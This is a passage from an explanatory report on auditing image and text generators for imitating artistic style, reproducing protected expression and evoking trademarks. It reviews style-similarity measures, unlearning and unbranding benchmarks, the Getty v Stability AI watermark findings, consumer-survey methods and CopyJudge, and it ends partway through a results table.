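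Contrastive Style Descriptors, which Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues published in 2024, replace the fixed list with a measure of distance. The researchers trained a network to give similar vectors to images with the same style label and different vectors to other images. They also trained it to ignore changes such as flipping or resizing a picture, but not changes in colour, because colour is part of style. To score an output, an auditor can average the vectors of an artist's known works and calculate

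style score = cos(output vector, average vector of the artist's works)

A score of 0.70 means little by itself. If works by the artist that were left out of the average typically score 0.72 and works by similar artists score 0.69, the output could belong to either group. If works by similar artists score only 0.40, the same 0.70 is good evidence of imitation. The comparison works best when all the pictures show similar subjects, because the vectors also carry some information about content. The style labels came from web captions, which are sometimes wrong.

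A single picture may also be a poor guide to an artist's style, which usually appears as a combination of traits across many works. ArtSavant, a tool that Mazda Moayeri and colleagues released in 2024, therefore examines sets of images. It compares an artist's works with those of 372 artists from WikiArt, an online art collection. One of its two methods classifies each image and combines the results for the set. The other labels elements of each image, such as technique or palette, and looks for a combination that recurs in the artist's work but not in the other artists' work. It then checks generated images for that combination. A lawyer or judge can inspect these labels more easily than a vector.

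A combination can look distinctive partly by chance. Suppose that 40% of artists use one element, 25% use another and 10% use a third. If the elements were independent, about

372 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 3.7

artists in the collection would use all three. Adding a fourth element that 10% of artists use reduces this to 0.37, so the combination would probably look unique. A search through enough elements will find a rare combination for almost any artist. An auditor should therefore choose the combination from half of the artist's works and check that it recurs in the other half. Even then, it is distinctive only compared with the artists in the collection, and a close rival may be missing.

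Moayeri and colleagues found that three generators, given simple prompts, risked copying the styles of only about 20% of the artists studied. The generators have since improved greatly, so this result is now mainly of historical interest. It is also weak evidence about contemporary illustrators, because the study's collection of famous painters represents them poorly.

### Comparing whole bodies of work

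Mukherjee and Chang's test also compares sets of images, but it needs no style labels. CLIP converts each image into a vector, and a formula called a kernel converts the distance between two vectors into a similarity between 0 and 1:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets the scale, and Mukherjee and Chang use the median distance between the images. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) between two sets is then

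MMD² = average k within set X + average k within set Y − 2 × average k between X and Y

If both sets of images come from the same source, images resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own, and MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.8 within one set, 0.7 within the other and 0.6 between them, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3.

To test whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers mix the images, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate MMD², repeating this 500 times. If fewer than 1% of the random splits give a value as large as the original, they conclude that the sources differ.

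The test compared human paintings in ten styles with pictures that Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion had generated in the same styles, using 250 images per style from each source. It found a difference between the human and generated sets in every style, but none in the 30 control comparisons, which split images from a single source. Six to ten images per source were usually enough to detect the difference. In the study that supplied the pictures, people correctly told the generated images from human art only about 58% of the time.

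Mukherjee and Chang then added newer generators and a second test on Monet. They collected 200 of his *Water Lilies* paintings and had each generator make 200 oil paintings of water lilies in his style.

| Mukherjee and Chang, MMD² from human works | Ten styles together | Monet's *Water Lilies* |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Diffusion (2021) | 0.078 | 0.181 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022) | 0.125 | 0.375 |
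| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 0.126 | 0.396 |
| FLUX (2024) | 0.167 | 0.545 |
| FLUX-Krea (2025) | 0.169 | 0.501 |

The distance from human art grew as the generators improved. Mukherjee and Chang take this as evidence that generators mostly combine learned patterns in new ways instead of repeating their training images. That is reasonable for typical outputs, but it doesn't show that the generators avoid imitating style, because two sets of images can also differ in subject, sharpness or visible flaws. For example, perfect imitations of Monet's haystacks would still differ from a set of his water lilies. Mukherjee and Chang also observe that the newer models often produce something closer to a photograph than a painting, so part of the increase may reflect worse imitation. FLUX-Krea, which its developer tuned for artistic images, came closer to Monet than FLUX did.

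The size of the result also depends heavily on the measuring tool. The average MMD² between human art and Stable Diffusion images was 0.235 with CLIP, 0.145 with DreamSim (a measure trained to match human judgements of similarity), and 0.047 with Stable Diffusion's own image encoder. Elsewhere, the paper reports an average of 0.837 for the same comparison with CLIP. An auditor should therefore compare values only within a single analysis.

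Rare copies barely affect the test. Suppose that a share ε of a generator's outputs simply repeats works from the human set and the rest are new. Then

MMD² = (1 − ε)² × MMD² for the new images alone

If FLUX copied a painting in one image out of 50, its Monet result would fall only from 0.545 to 0.523, so a generator could easily pass as distinct while regularly reproducing protected pictures.

Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge this weakness and add a nearest-neighbour check. For each of 2,500 images from a generator, they found the most similar of 2,500 human works by three measures: CLIP for content, SSIM for structure, and LPIPS for features that people tend to notice. They flagged an image if it was closer to a human work than 99% of the human works were to their own nearest neighbours in the same style. They flagged no images from Stable Diffusion and seven from Latent Diffusion, and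 all seven showed different subjects from the paintings they matched.

This is weak evidence that the generators do not copy. The 2,500 works are a tiny sample of the training data, so the check would miss a copy of any other painting. The threshold may also be lenient if the closest human pairs include works by the same artist, such as two versions of one scene. An audit for copies of a living illustrator's work would need as much of that illustrator's published work as possible.

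To test erasure, an auditor could compare an artist's works with images that the unedited and edited models generate from the same prompts. MMD² should be higher for the edited model if the edit removed the style. It would also be higher if the edit damaged the model generally, so the auditor should repeat the comparison for an artist whose style the edit was meant to leave intact.

### Style, plot and character in prose

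A novelist's style includes vocabulary and sentence rhythm, while a novel's protected expression can also include its developed characters and detailed plot. A search for shared phrases would miss a story that repeats the plot in new words.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, developed PSALM, a system that compares a source text with a model's output under their reading of European Union law. Six of its ten evaluators measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, sequence of scenes and fictional world. The other four check for reasons a similarity might be allowed: parody, pastiche (open imitation of another work's style), quotation and *scènes à faire*.

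Each evaluator asks the language model GPT-5-nano a set of narrower questions. For plot, these cover the order and causes of events, the overall structure, the conflicts, the turning points, the handling of time and how the threads come together. The model then weighs its answers and chooses one of five verdicts, scored 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The order of events counts heavily and generic plot functions count little, much as Judge Hand gave less protection to more general patterns. Scharrenberg and Sun chose the weights themselves and did not calibrate them against court decisions.

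The researchers tested PSALM on 50 pairs of short texts, five for each evaluator, and ran each pair five times. Every evaluator came within 0.1 of the expected score in at least 92% of runs. The character and pastiche evaluators had the largest errors. The researchers had written the pairs to be clear examples of each level of similarity, so the test shows only that the language model applies their definitions consistently. They therefore claim that PSALM's measurements are stable, but not that they are legally valid, which copyright experts would have to establish by judging realistic disputed texts.

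Scharrenberg and Sun then used PSALM to test unlearning. They trained a small Llama 3.2 model on about 500 prompts paired with passages from Dutch literature published before 1900, which they had translated into English and modern Dutch. After training, they tried to make the model forget roughly 130 of these passages.

| Scharrenberg and Sun, English passages to forget (0–1) | Original model | After training | After unlearning |
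|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style and narrative voice | 0.18 | 1.00 | about 0.25–0.35 |
| Character, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 | 0.99 | about 0.15–0.35 |

Exact copying of these passages fell from almost 100% to zero. The style scores stayed somewhat above those of the original model, and a few outputs were still very similar to the source, mostly in their characters or fictional world. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that unlearning removes exact wording more completely than style and structure.

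The comparison with the original model is not quite fair, because that model received general prompts about themes in the books, while the trained models received the training prompts, which mention specific characters, settings and events. Some of the remaining similarity may therefore come from the prompts. An auditor could separate the two effects by giving all three models the same prompts. The training also exposed the models to a few works far more heavily than ordinary training would, so the scores near 1.00 are closer to an upper limit than a typical result.

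Earlier research found non-literal copying in ordinary models. CopyBench, a benchmark that Tong Chen and colleagues published in 2024, has models write stories from the openings of published novels and checks the results for events and characters from the real books. Literal copying rose from 0.2% in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 10.5% in the 70-billion-parameter version, while non-literal copying more than doubled from 2.3%. Defences applied during generation mainly reduced literal copying. These models are old, but the results show why a filter for matching text is not enough.

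Scharrenberg and Sun cite a 2025 study by Jia and colleagues, who found that a model can pass unlearning tests on the removed texts and still reproduce related material, such as fan fiction based on them. This resembles how image edits fail on indirect prompts. An audit of a novel's removal should therefore include requests that describe its situation without naming the book or its characters.

An automatic judge can make such an audit affordable, and there is some evidence that software can approximate human judgements of stories. Scharrenberg and Sun report that an earlier system, AIStorySimilarity, reached correlations of 0.72 to 0.85 with human ratings of plot and character. However, those ratings measured similarity, not whether a shared plot was generic or protected.

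### Reporting style and expression separately

An audit should report two rates for an artist or author. The first is the share of outputs that imitate the style, with the unedited model and similar artists as comparisons. The second is the share that reproduces protected expression from identified works, such as a distinctive composition or a detailed sequence of events. Averaging PSALM's six similarity scores would hide this difference. A text that perfectly matched its source only in writing style and narrative voice would average 0.33, the same as one that perfectly matched it only in character and plot.

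An edit can also change one rate without changing the other. Suppose an unedited model reproduces an illustrator's drawing, including its characters, poses and layout. After erasure, the model might draw the same scene in a plain cartoon style. A style classifier would count this as a success, and so would Fuchi and Takagi's score, which rewards an edit for leaving the rest of the image unchanged. But the layout and characters may be what copyright protects, so the auditor needs to compare the outputs with the illustrator's individual drawings even when the style is gone.

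## Logos, product shapes and recognition of a brand

A trademark is a sign, such as a name or a logo, that tells buyers which company a product comes from. The law protects trademarks because buyers rely on them, however little creativity went into making them. Protection can last as long as the company keeps using the sign. The Coca-Cola bottle, which dates from 1915, is still a trademark, although copyright in American drawings published that year has expired.

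Recognition matters more in trademark law than in copyright, because a logo only works if people recognise it. But an image does not infringe a trademark just because viewers recognise a brand in it. The owner usually has to show that buyers are likely to be confused, or that the association harms a well-known mark.

### Confusion about who made the product

In the United States, confusion means that buyers are likely to think the trademark owner made, sponsored or approved someone else's product. Courts weigh several factors, which vary slightly between regions. The Ninth Circuit set out its eight factors in *AMF v. Sleekcraft* (1979), a dispute between the makers of Slickcraft and Sleekcraft boats. The table applies these factors to an invented case in which a shop advertises its own trainers with a generated picture of a shoe that looks like a Nike.

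| *Sleekcraft* factor | The shop's picture |
|---|---|
| Strength of the mark | Nike's swoosh is famous, which helps Nike |
| Relatedness of the goods | Both companies sell shoes |
| Similarity of the marks | Depends on the shape the generator drew |
| Actual confusion | Customers may have asked the shop about its "Nikes" |
| Marketing channels | Both companies sell online |
| Buyers' degree of care | People take less care over cheap trainers than over a boat |
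| Defendant's intent | The shop may have prompted for a Nike |
| Likely expansion into the other's market | Adds little, since both already sell shoes |

In *Sleekcraft*, the trial judge found no infringement, but the Ninth Circuit reversed because the names looked and sounded alike and the boats were closely related. Judges weigh the factors rather than simply count them, and the importance of each factor can vary greatly from case to case.

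Of the factors that courts weigh in deciding trademark infringement, only the similarity of the marks depends mainly on the generator. If a painter used a generated picture of the Nike logo in a work about consumerism, few viewers would think that Nike had made the painting. An auditor who measures how often a model still produces a logo after its removal therefore can't work out how often the images would infringe without knowing how people will use them.

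### Famous marks and product shapes

The owner of a famous mark can also sue for dilution, which doesn't require confusion. US law recognises two kinds. Blurring weakens the link between the mark and its owner, as might happen if unrelated companies sold Nike pianos and Nike soup. Tarnishment harms the mark's reputation. To count as famous, a mark must be widely recognised by the general public. The law exempts some uses, including news reporting, criticism and non-commercial use.

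Companies often want more control over how their brands appear than trademark law gives them. Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* that Apple reportedly doesn't let film villains use its products on screen, yet generators readily draw burning Teslas and hackers with Apple laptops. Such pictures may embarrass a company, but its product-placement rules bind only those who agree to them. An audit for a brand owner may still count these images, as long as it does not call them dilution.

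Trade dress, which the artists in *Andersen* claim for their styles, can protect a product's shape as well as its packaging. To protect a shape, the owner must show that the public associates it with a single maker. The shape also cannot be functional, which means it cannot be essential to the product's use or purpose, or affect its cost or quality. In *TrafFix v. Marketing Displays* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to protect a pair of springs that kept road signs upright in the wind, even if buyers associated the design with one company.

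Functionality plays a role here similar to that of filtration in copyright. An auditor should separate the features a product needs from those that identify its maker. For example, a car needs an air intake, but it doesn't need BMW's pair of kidney-shaped grilles.

### Watermarks in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court had to decide whether images generated by Stable Diffusion infringed Getty's trademarks. Getty licenses photographs and illustrations, some under the name iStock, and puts watermarks on the previews. Stable Diffusion was trained on many of these previews and sometimes added an imitation watermark to new pictures.

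Getty dropped its main copyright claims during the trial. It accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the allegedly infringing pictures. The trademark claims remained, as did a narrower claim that the model itself was an infringing copy.

Getty first had to show, for each version of Stable Diffusion, that at least one user in the UK had received a picture with each watermark. Stability did not argue that a small number of such pictures would be too trivial to count. The findings for versions 1.1 to 1.4 cover only Stability's own services, since the judge held that another group was responsible for releasing the weights.

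| Stable Diffusion version | A UK user probably saw a Getty watermark | A UK user probably saw an iStock watermark | Infringement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | Yes | Yes | iStock marks |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Yes | No evidence | Getty marks |
| XL and 1.6 | No evidence | No evidence | None |

The judge found that a significant proportion of users were likely to be confused. People who downloaded the model or wrote their own software for it would know that Getty hadn't supplied the picture, but many would assume that Stability had a licence to train on Getty's photographs. Some users of DreamStudio, Stability's website for the general public, might think that the picture came from Getty. One user had asked how Stable Diffusion licensed material from iStock, which supported this finding.

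English law treats recognition and confusion separately. A mark does not cause confusion merely by bringing another to mind. A viewer who notices a Getty watermark has recognised the brand, but would be confused if they concluded that Getty must have approved the generator.

Getty also claimed that Stability had harmed the reputation and distinctiveness of its marks and taken unfair advantage of them. Stability didn't dispute that users would mentally link the generated watermarks with the real ones. That link was not enough on its own, because Getty also had to show that it caused one of these injuries, which requires a change in consumers' economic behaviour or a serious risk of one. The judge dismissed the claim.

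The judge based her findings of infringement on three example pictures because the watermarks ranged from nearly perfect to unreadable smears. She said it was impossible to know how many similar pictures users had generated, and called Getty's success "historic and extremely limited in scope". Because legibility varies this much, an auditor should record both whether a watermark is present and how legible it is.

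### Prompts unlike those of real users

Getty's team tried four kinds of prompt: captions copied from its websites, ChatGPT's rewordings of those captions, new captions in the same style, and short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art". All four kinds produced watermarks in at least some of the older versions. The judge accepted only the short prompts as representative of real use.

Evidence about what users really type counted heavily against using copied captions as prompts. In a sample of 10,000 prompts from Stability's users, none matched ten or more words of a Getty caption, and only one, the commonplace "a flower in the middle of the desert", matched five or more. Users of Getty's own image generator sometimes pasted in captions, with about 15 such matches per 10,000 prompts, so habits on one service are a poor guide to habits on another. The Stability sample was not ideal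 for the older versions, since it came from people using XL and 1.6 in 2025.

The evidence for the short prompts was also limited. Users had posted "vector art" pictures with iStock watermarks online. For "news photo", someone had made a picture of Donald Trump behind bars with version 1.5, which was not part of the case. The judge inferred that people in the UK had used the phrase with the other versions too, partly because users of image generators often add stock phrases to make pictures look realistic.

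Stability generated 4,000 images from each of four model versions, using 1,000 random prompts from real users, and none had watermarks. The High Court gave this test little weight, and experts for both sides thought it probably underestimated the problem. No watermarks appeared even in version 1.4's images, although Stability had conceded that watermarks were "non-trivial" in the 1.x versions. If one image in 2,000 had a watermark, a sample of 4,000 independent images would contain no watermarks about 14% of the time. At the same watermark rate, a service producing 2 million images a day would generate about 1,000 with watermarks.

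Both sides' experts agreed that Getty's prompts could prove only that watermarks were possible. Indirect prompts written to defeat an erasure likewise prove only that a failure is possible. An audit therefore needs one set of prompts designed to find failures and another sampled from what customers type. For the first set, the auditor should record any evidence that real users write similar prompts.

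Getty could have looked for such evidence in the more than 243 million pictures that DreamStudio users had generated and Stability held, but it did not pursue them after Stability's lawyers said that the transfer would take 472 hours. The judge held that Getty could not complain about the consequences. She also disregarded a watermarked picture from XL because someone at Stability had made it before the public release, while the company was still removing watermarked images from the training data. An auditor should therefore record exactly which version of a model produced each output.

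That cleaning seems to have worked well for ordinary use. In its main experiments, Getty tried 2,600 times to produce its watermark with XL and 1.6 and never succeeded. But in separate experiments, it obtained one watermarked picture from XL and three from 1.6, using copied or reworded captions and a prompt that included Getty's name. The judge considered these prompts unrepresentative, but the pictures show that both versions could still produce the watermark.

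In December 2025, the same High Court judge allowed Getty to appeal on its remaining copyright claim in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, but refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks. Stability would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal concerns whether a model that stores no copies of the photographs can be an infringing copy, so a win for Getty would not in itself alter the trademark findings.

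### Removing the brand but keeping the product

Brand owners rarely want a generator to stop drawing shoes or cars. Malarz and colleagues therefore define a task called unbranding, in which the model still draws the product but leaves out its logo and any distinctive shape. The definition uses a detector h, which gives 1 if an image shows the brand and 0 if it doesn't, and a function ψ, which removes the brand and changes as little else as possible. Where the unedited model would have produced image x, the edited model should produce

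ψ(x) if h(x) = 1, and x otherwise

The paper's formula expresses this less well than the surrounding text, which makes the intention clear. The formula gives each branded image the probability of its unbranded version, which, read literally, would still allow branded images. The paper's definition of ordinary erasure, by contrast, gives any image of the target a probability of zero without specifying a replacement.

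The benchmark has 1,759 prompts for 12 brands, including Nike, Apple, Coca-Cola and BMW. For each brand, about 50 prompts name it, as in "BMW car", and up to 100 only hint at it, as in "German car". GPT-5 filled in a template that also describes the product's features, setting, lighting and style. The researchers generated trial images and discarded prompts when a captioning model did not name the brand. People then checked the remaining prompts.

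A vision-language model classifies each image as one of the 12 brands or "no brand", and the brand-presence score is the share of images classified as the intended brand. The average score across brands was 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.62 for Stable Diffusion XL, 0.75 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 0.73 and 0.74 for two versions of FLUX. Apple rose from 0.34 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.81 in FLUX.1-dev, while the airline Emirates rose only from 0.93 to 0.96. Tests on the oldest model can therefore miss much of what newer models generate.

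The car brands scored only 0.53 to 0.57 on FLUX.1-dev, perhaps partly because a prompt can fit more than one brand. "German car" describes an Audi or a Mercedes as well as a BMW, and all three are in the benchmark. If the generator draws an Audi for a BMW prompt, the image counts as free of the target brand. The main results also combine explicit and indirect prompts, so they do not show whether an edit mainly blocked the name, as MACE appeared to do in EMMA's logo results.

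### A score that rewards doing nothing

Malarz and colleagues combine brand presence B with a similarity score S, which measures how much of the original picture survives. CLIP first rejects images that have changed too much, giving them zero. A vision-language model then rates the others from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore the missing logo, and the result is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The combined score is

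U = ½S + ½(1 − B)

The best result was 66.95%, for UCE on Stable Diffusion XL. The more extensive version of ESD scored 50% on the same generator, with B and S both at zero. It removed every sign of the brand but left nothing recognisable of the original picture. Removing the brand counts for half of the score, so a blank image would also get 50%.

The formula is even kinder to a model that nobody has edited. The unedited Stable Diffusion XL produced the brand in 58.39% of images in the ESD comparison. If identical pictures receive full marks for similarity, its score is

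½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 0.5839) = 0.708

or about 71%, which is higher than any edited model's score. The unedited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev would also beat all of their edits.

A harmonic mean avoids both problems, because it is zero if either part is zero. In the formula below, B₀ is the brand's rate before the edit and R is the share of branded images that the edit eliminated:

R = 1 − B/B₀, and score = 2RS / (R + S)

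The last column of the table applies it to some of the published results.

| Generator and method | Brand before | Brand after | Similarity | Published score | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, ESD on cross-attention only | 46.8% | 23.7% | 43.5% | 59.9% | 46% |
| SD 1.4, MACE | 46.8% | 20.8% | 10.7% | 45.0% | 18% |
| SD XL, UCE | 53.7% | 32.0% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 50% |
| SD XL, more extensive ESD | 58.4% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
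| FLUX.1-dev, ESD on cross-attention only | 74.7% | 18.2% | 13.7% | 47.8% | 23% |
| FLUX.1-dev, EraseAnything | 69.7% | 57.7% | 71.2% | 56.7% | 28% |
| SD XL, unedited (assumed similarity) | 58.4% | 58.4% | 100% | 71% | 0% |

UCE still ranks first, but the table shows more clearly that about 60% of the brand's appearances survived its edit. On FLUX.1-dev, EraseAnything kept most of the picture and most of the branding, while ESD removed most of both. An audit should report the rates for picture and branding separately, as it should the components of Fuchi and Takagi's combined score.

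### What the judge recognised

Malarz and colleagues also tested whether the vision-language model could recognise a brand from the product's shape alone. They digitally painted over the logos in 99 generated pictures of BMWs. The model still chose BMW for all 99, as it had when the logos were visible. In one example, its written reasoning mentioned the double grille and the headlights.

This is good evidence that the model uses more than the logo, but the fixed list made the task easy. The only other car brands on it were Audi and Mercedes, and the instructions told the model to look for distinctive design. The experiment also didn't test other cars, and the 100% would be much weaker evidence if the model also answered "BMW" for many unbranded saloons. An auditor could check this by showing the model logo-free pictures of several makes, including some not on the list, and asking for open-ended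 answers.

A separate test suggests that such mistakes are common. The researchers compared several judges on 1,200 branded images and 1,200 images from generic prompts. The judge they chose reported a brand in 21% of the unbranded images. The paper gives this judge's overall accuracy as 90.8%, but that many false alarms would limit accuracy to about 89%, so the two figures cannot both describe these 2,400 images.

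The fifth includes mistakes for any of the 12 brands, whereas brand presence counts only the intended one, so the relevant error is probably smaller for most targets. It could still be large for products that resemble the target, such as a plain cola bottle when the target is Coca-Cola. Successful unbranding should produce this kind of image, so the judge may penalise the best edits most.

The judge's answers show only that software associates the shape of BMW's grille with the company, which doesn't establish that the grille has legal protection as trade dress. A court would want evidence of whether the public makes the same association, and would also consider whether the shape was functional.

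### Brands in text

A chatbot can evoke a brand by describing a curved bottle with white script on a red label. *LLM Unbranding* (Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues, 2026) calls such cues "textual trade dress", a category that also includes slogans and characteristic phrases. The term is looser than the legal one. A slogan can be a trademark, but describing Coca-Cola's bottle in words is different from selling a product in it.

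Their benchmark covers 20 brands with more than 5,300 prompts of six kinds. The least direct are requests for an example of a product, a recommendation or an everyday scene. Others use a slogan, describe the product without naming its maker, or concern the company's history. Zou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DOGS*, also vary how direct the prompts are, testing a logo generator with brand, company and design prompts.

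Ożóg and colleagues tested four language models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, comparing four unlearning methods that retrain the weights with two that only add instructions. One of the two uses a fixed instruction not to mention the brand, and the other, MUTE, searches for a better instruction. A language model writes up to 24 candidate instructions, a second model scores them, and the five best become the basis for new versions. After three rounds of revision, MUTE keeps the candidate with the highest harmonic mean of how often the tested model avoids the brand and how often it answers unrelated questions correctly.

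The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the share of responses that name any brand minus the share that name the target, assuming both rates cover the same responses.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Names the target brand | Contains its textual trade dress | Names only other brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.5% | 37.1% | 23.2% |
| SimNPO (retrains the weights) | 39.2% | 23.0% | 33.1% |
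| Fixed instruction | 2.6% | 22.4% | 15.2% |
| MUTE | 1.2% | 10.7% | 14.6% |

The fixed instruction removed about 95% of the mentions of the name but only 40% of the descriptive cues, while MUTE removed about 71% of the cues. The fixed instruction's gap between names and descriptions resembles the one in image generators, although here the model was following an instruction and its weights were unedited. On Mistral 7B, however, the fixed instruction left slightly fewer cues than MUTE (20.2% compared with 21.5%).

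MUTE's success seems to come partly from avoiding brands in general, although the researchers interpret its low rate for all brands as a sign that it is selective. A model that avoided only Nike should mention Adidas at least as often as before, and SimNPO's responses did shift towards other brands. With MUTE, however, the share of responses naming only other brands (last column) fell from 23.2% to 14.6% on Llama and from about 19% to 7% on Qwen3-14B.

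MUTE may also have overfitted to its judge, because the same model, Qwen3-32B, scored both the candidates during the search and the final answers. The final questions were new, which rules out simple memorisation, but an instruction could still score well because this judge tends to miss certain cues. A different judge or a sample of human readers would be a better check. Like a filter, MUTE also leaves the model's weights unchanged.

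### A survey with a control group

Trademark lawyers use surveys, a better-established way to find out what people think. In *Union Carbide v. Ever-Ready* (1976), the owner of the Eveready battery brand sued a company that sold Ever-Ready lamps. Interviewers showed people a lamp and asked who they thought "puts out" the product and why. Some respondents named batteries instead of the company, and the appeals court in Chicago accepted this as evidence that they had the battery maker in mind.

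Surveys in this style start with an open question, because a list of brands would suggest the answer. A modern survey also has a control group, whose members see a product that lacks the disputed feature but is otherwise as similar as possible. Some people name the market leader whatever they see, so researchers subtract the rate at which the control group names the brand from the test group's rate to get the net rate.

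An auditor can adapt this method to a model from which a brand has been erased. Suppose a developer has edited an image generator to remove Coca-Cola, including the shape of its bottle. The auditor prompts the edited model for cola in a curved glass bottle, without naming the brand, and takes a random sample of the outputs. An artist makes the controls by giving the bottles in these pictures straight sides, leaving the lighting, colour and background unchanged. Each respondent sees only one picture, because seeing several would reveal what the survey is about. Neither the respondents nor the interviewers know which company commissioned the survey.

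The first question is "Which company or brand, if any, does this picture bring to mind?" A second asks who made or approved the product shown, and respondents can say they don't know. The question "What makes you say that?" follows each answer. The numbers below are invented.

| Edited model | Test images | Controls | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola comes to mind | 34% | 12% | 22% |
| Coca-Cola made or approved the product | 14% | 6% | 8% |

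Without the controls, the auditor would report that a third of people recognised the brand. The net 22% is a better estimate of the curved shape's effect. It may be slightly low, because some people who recognised the bottle would have guessed Coca-Cola anyway. If everyone else guesses at the control rate, the share who truly recognise it is 0.22 / 0.88, or 25%. Courts generally use the simple difference between the test and control rates.

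The second row is closer to the legal test for confusion. US courts have often accepted net rates above about 15% as evidence of likely confusion and treated rates below 10% as evidence against it, though there is no fixed threshold. On these numbers, the edited model still evokes Coca-Cola fairly often, but the survey gives little support for a claim of confusion. The result could change if respondents saw the bottle in a shop's advertisement, so the survey should show the pictures in the setting where customers will see them.

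The choice of controls can decide the outcome. If the control bottles kept a gentler version of the curve, 30% of people might still name Coca-Cola, and the net rate would fall to 4%. If the controls were milk cartons, only 2% might name it, and the net rate would rise to 32%. Using the curved bottles would remove part of the effect the auditor wants to measure, and using the milk cartons would leave in everything that makes people think of cola. Functional features, such as the neck and the cap, belong in both the test images and the controls.

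The survey should also include the unedited model. Suppose that 60% of people who see its pictures think of Coca-Cola, and that 12% again do so when shown straight-sided versions of those bottles. The net rate before erasure is then 48%, and the surviving share is 22/48, or 46%. The raw percentages would give 34/60, or 57%, because they include guesses, which act like a classifier's false alarms.

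English courts give surveys less weight. In a case about ordinary goods, a judge may decide how the average consumer would react without hearing from any consumers. A claim of confusion can succeed without evidence that anyone was actually confused.

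## Deciding whether an output is too similar

A survey like the one for the Coca-Cola bottle measures what people recognise, which is only one meaning of "too similar". An auditor may want to know any of three things about an output:

- whether the target is present, which someone with good reference pictures can usually settle
- whether an ordinary person would recognise it
- whether the picture takes enough protected expression to infringe

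Asking whether people recognise a work in an output can give a different answer from asking whether the output infringes. People may recognise a character from unprotected traits. They may also miss one that is there, such as Mario standing in a crowd, too small for most viewers to notice. A close copy of an unknown illustrator's drawing can infringe even though nobody recognises it.

| Tool | What it measures | Closest question |
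|---|---|---|
| Pixel or perceptual distance | How far two pictures differ, place by place | Presence, but only for near-copies |
| Embedding similarity | Whether a network gives two pictures similar vectors | Presence, loosely |
| Vision-language model that names what it sees | Whether software recognises the target | Presence |
| Ordinary people answering an open question | Whether the target comes to mind | Recognition |
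| Lawyers with a list of protected traits | Whether an expert thinks the output takes too much | Protected expression |

### Distances between pictures

The simplest measure subtracts one picture from the other, pixel by pixel:

distance = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Moving a character slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison finds little except exact copies. LPIPS, a perceptual distance, compares the features that a neural network extracts at each location, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. It tolerates small changes better, but it still compares each part of one picture with the same part of the other.

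Embedding similarity is the cosine between the vectors that a network produces for two whole pictures. It depends on what the network learned to treat as alike. SSCD, a copy-detection network, learned to give similar vectors to a picture and altered versions of it, such as crops.

All of these similarity measures can fail when a character appears in a new pose. If the reference picture shows Mario facing forwards, a generated Mario running in profile has a different outline and may also have a different background. A generic plumber in the same pose as the reference may score as more similar. An auditor can compare each output with many reference pictures and keep the highest score. However, each added reference gives unrelated images another chance to score highly, so the threshold has to rise with the number of references.

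*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi et al., 2025) tested several measures on ten cartoon characters and ten famous artworks, with one "infringing" and one "non-infringing" image of each from each of three generators. This gave 60 images of characters and 60 of artworks. SSCD classified 90% of the artwork images correctly but only 58% of the character images. The published scores imply that it flagged all 30 infringing character images and 25 of the 30 non-infringing ones. Much of the gap is probably because an imitation of the *Mona Lisa* usually keeps the original's pose and layout, whereas a generated SpongeBob can be doing anything.

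A shared subject or genre causes the opposite error. Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic to Structure*, used DINO, a general-purpose image network, to find the closest match to each picture in a set. The matches often showed the same kind of thing, such as another dog or bathtub, in a different layout. A network like this may rate two unrelated characters as similar because both are superheroes in capes.

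Huang and colleagues instead trained a network to match pictures by layout, using pairs they generated with the same layout but different subjects. On 513 artificial pairs, the network ranked the right match first 67% of the time, compared with 42% for the best older network. On 30 pairs from real disputes, it did so for 19 pairs, compared with 17 for the best older network. Most of the improvement disappeared on the real pairs, though 30 pairs are too few to be sure.

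Scores from vision-language models have a similar problem. *PairBench* (2025) tested a range of these models on rating the similarity of images and found that none was best in every case, so a model that works for one kind of target needs to be checked again before it is used for another.

### CopyJudge

Liu and colleagues built CopyJudge to imitate the abstraction, filtration and comparison that American courts use for software. It takes a generated picture and a reference picture and works in four steps:

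1. A vision-language model describes both pictures, including their composition, themes, colours, textures and unusual details.
2. A second model filters out generic concepts, common patterns and public-domain material.
3. Three copies of GPT-4o compare the pictures, using the remaining elements and some example pairs with similarity scores from people. Each gives a score from 0 to 1, a confidence and a reason. They then read one another's answers and may revise their own, for up to five rounds, until the scores are close.
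4. A final model combines the answers into one score, and the program reports infringement if it exceeds a threshold.

Besides the characters and artworks, Liu and colleagues used D-Rep, a set of 4,000 test pairs that people had scored for similarity from 0 to 5. They counted a score of 4 or 5 as infringement. The last row of the table is calculated from the published scores, which imply that about 27% of the D-Rep pairs count as infringing.

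| Accuracy in Liu and colleagues' tests | D-Rep | Characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 26.9% | 56.7% | 66.7% |
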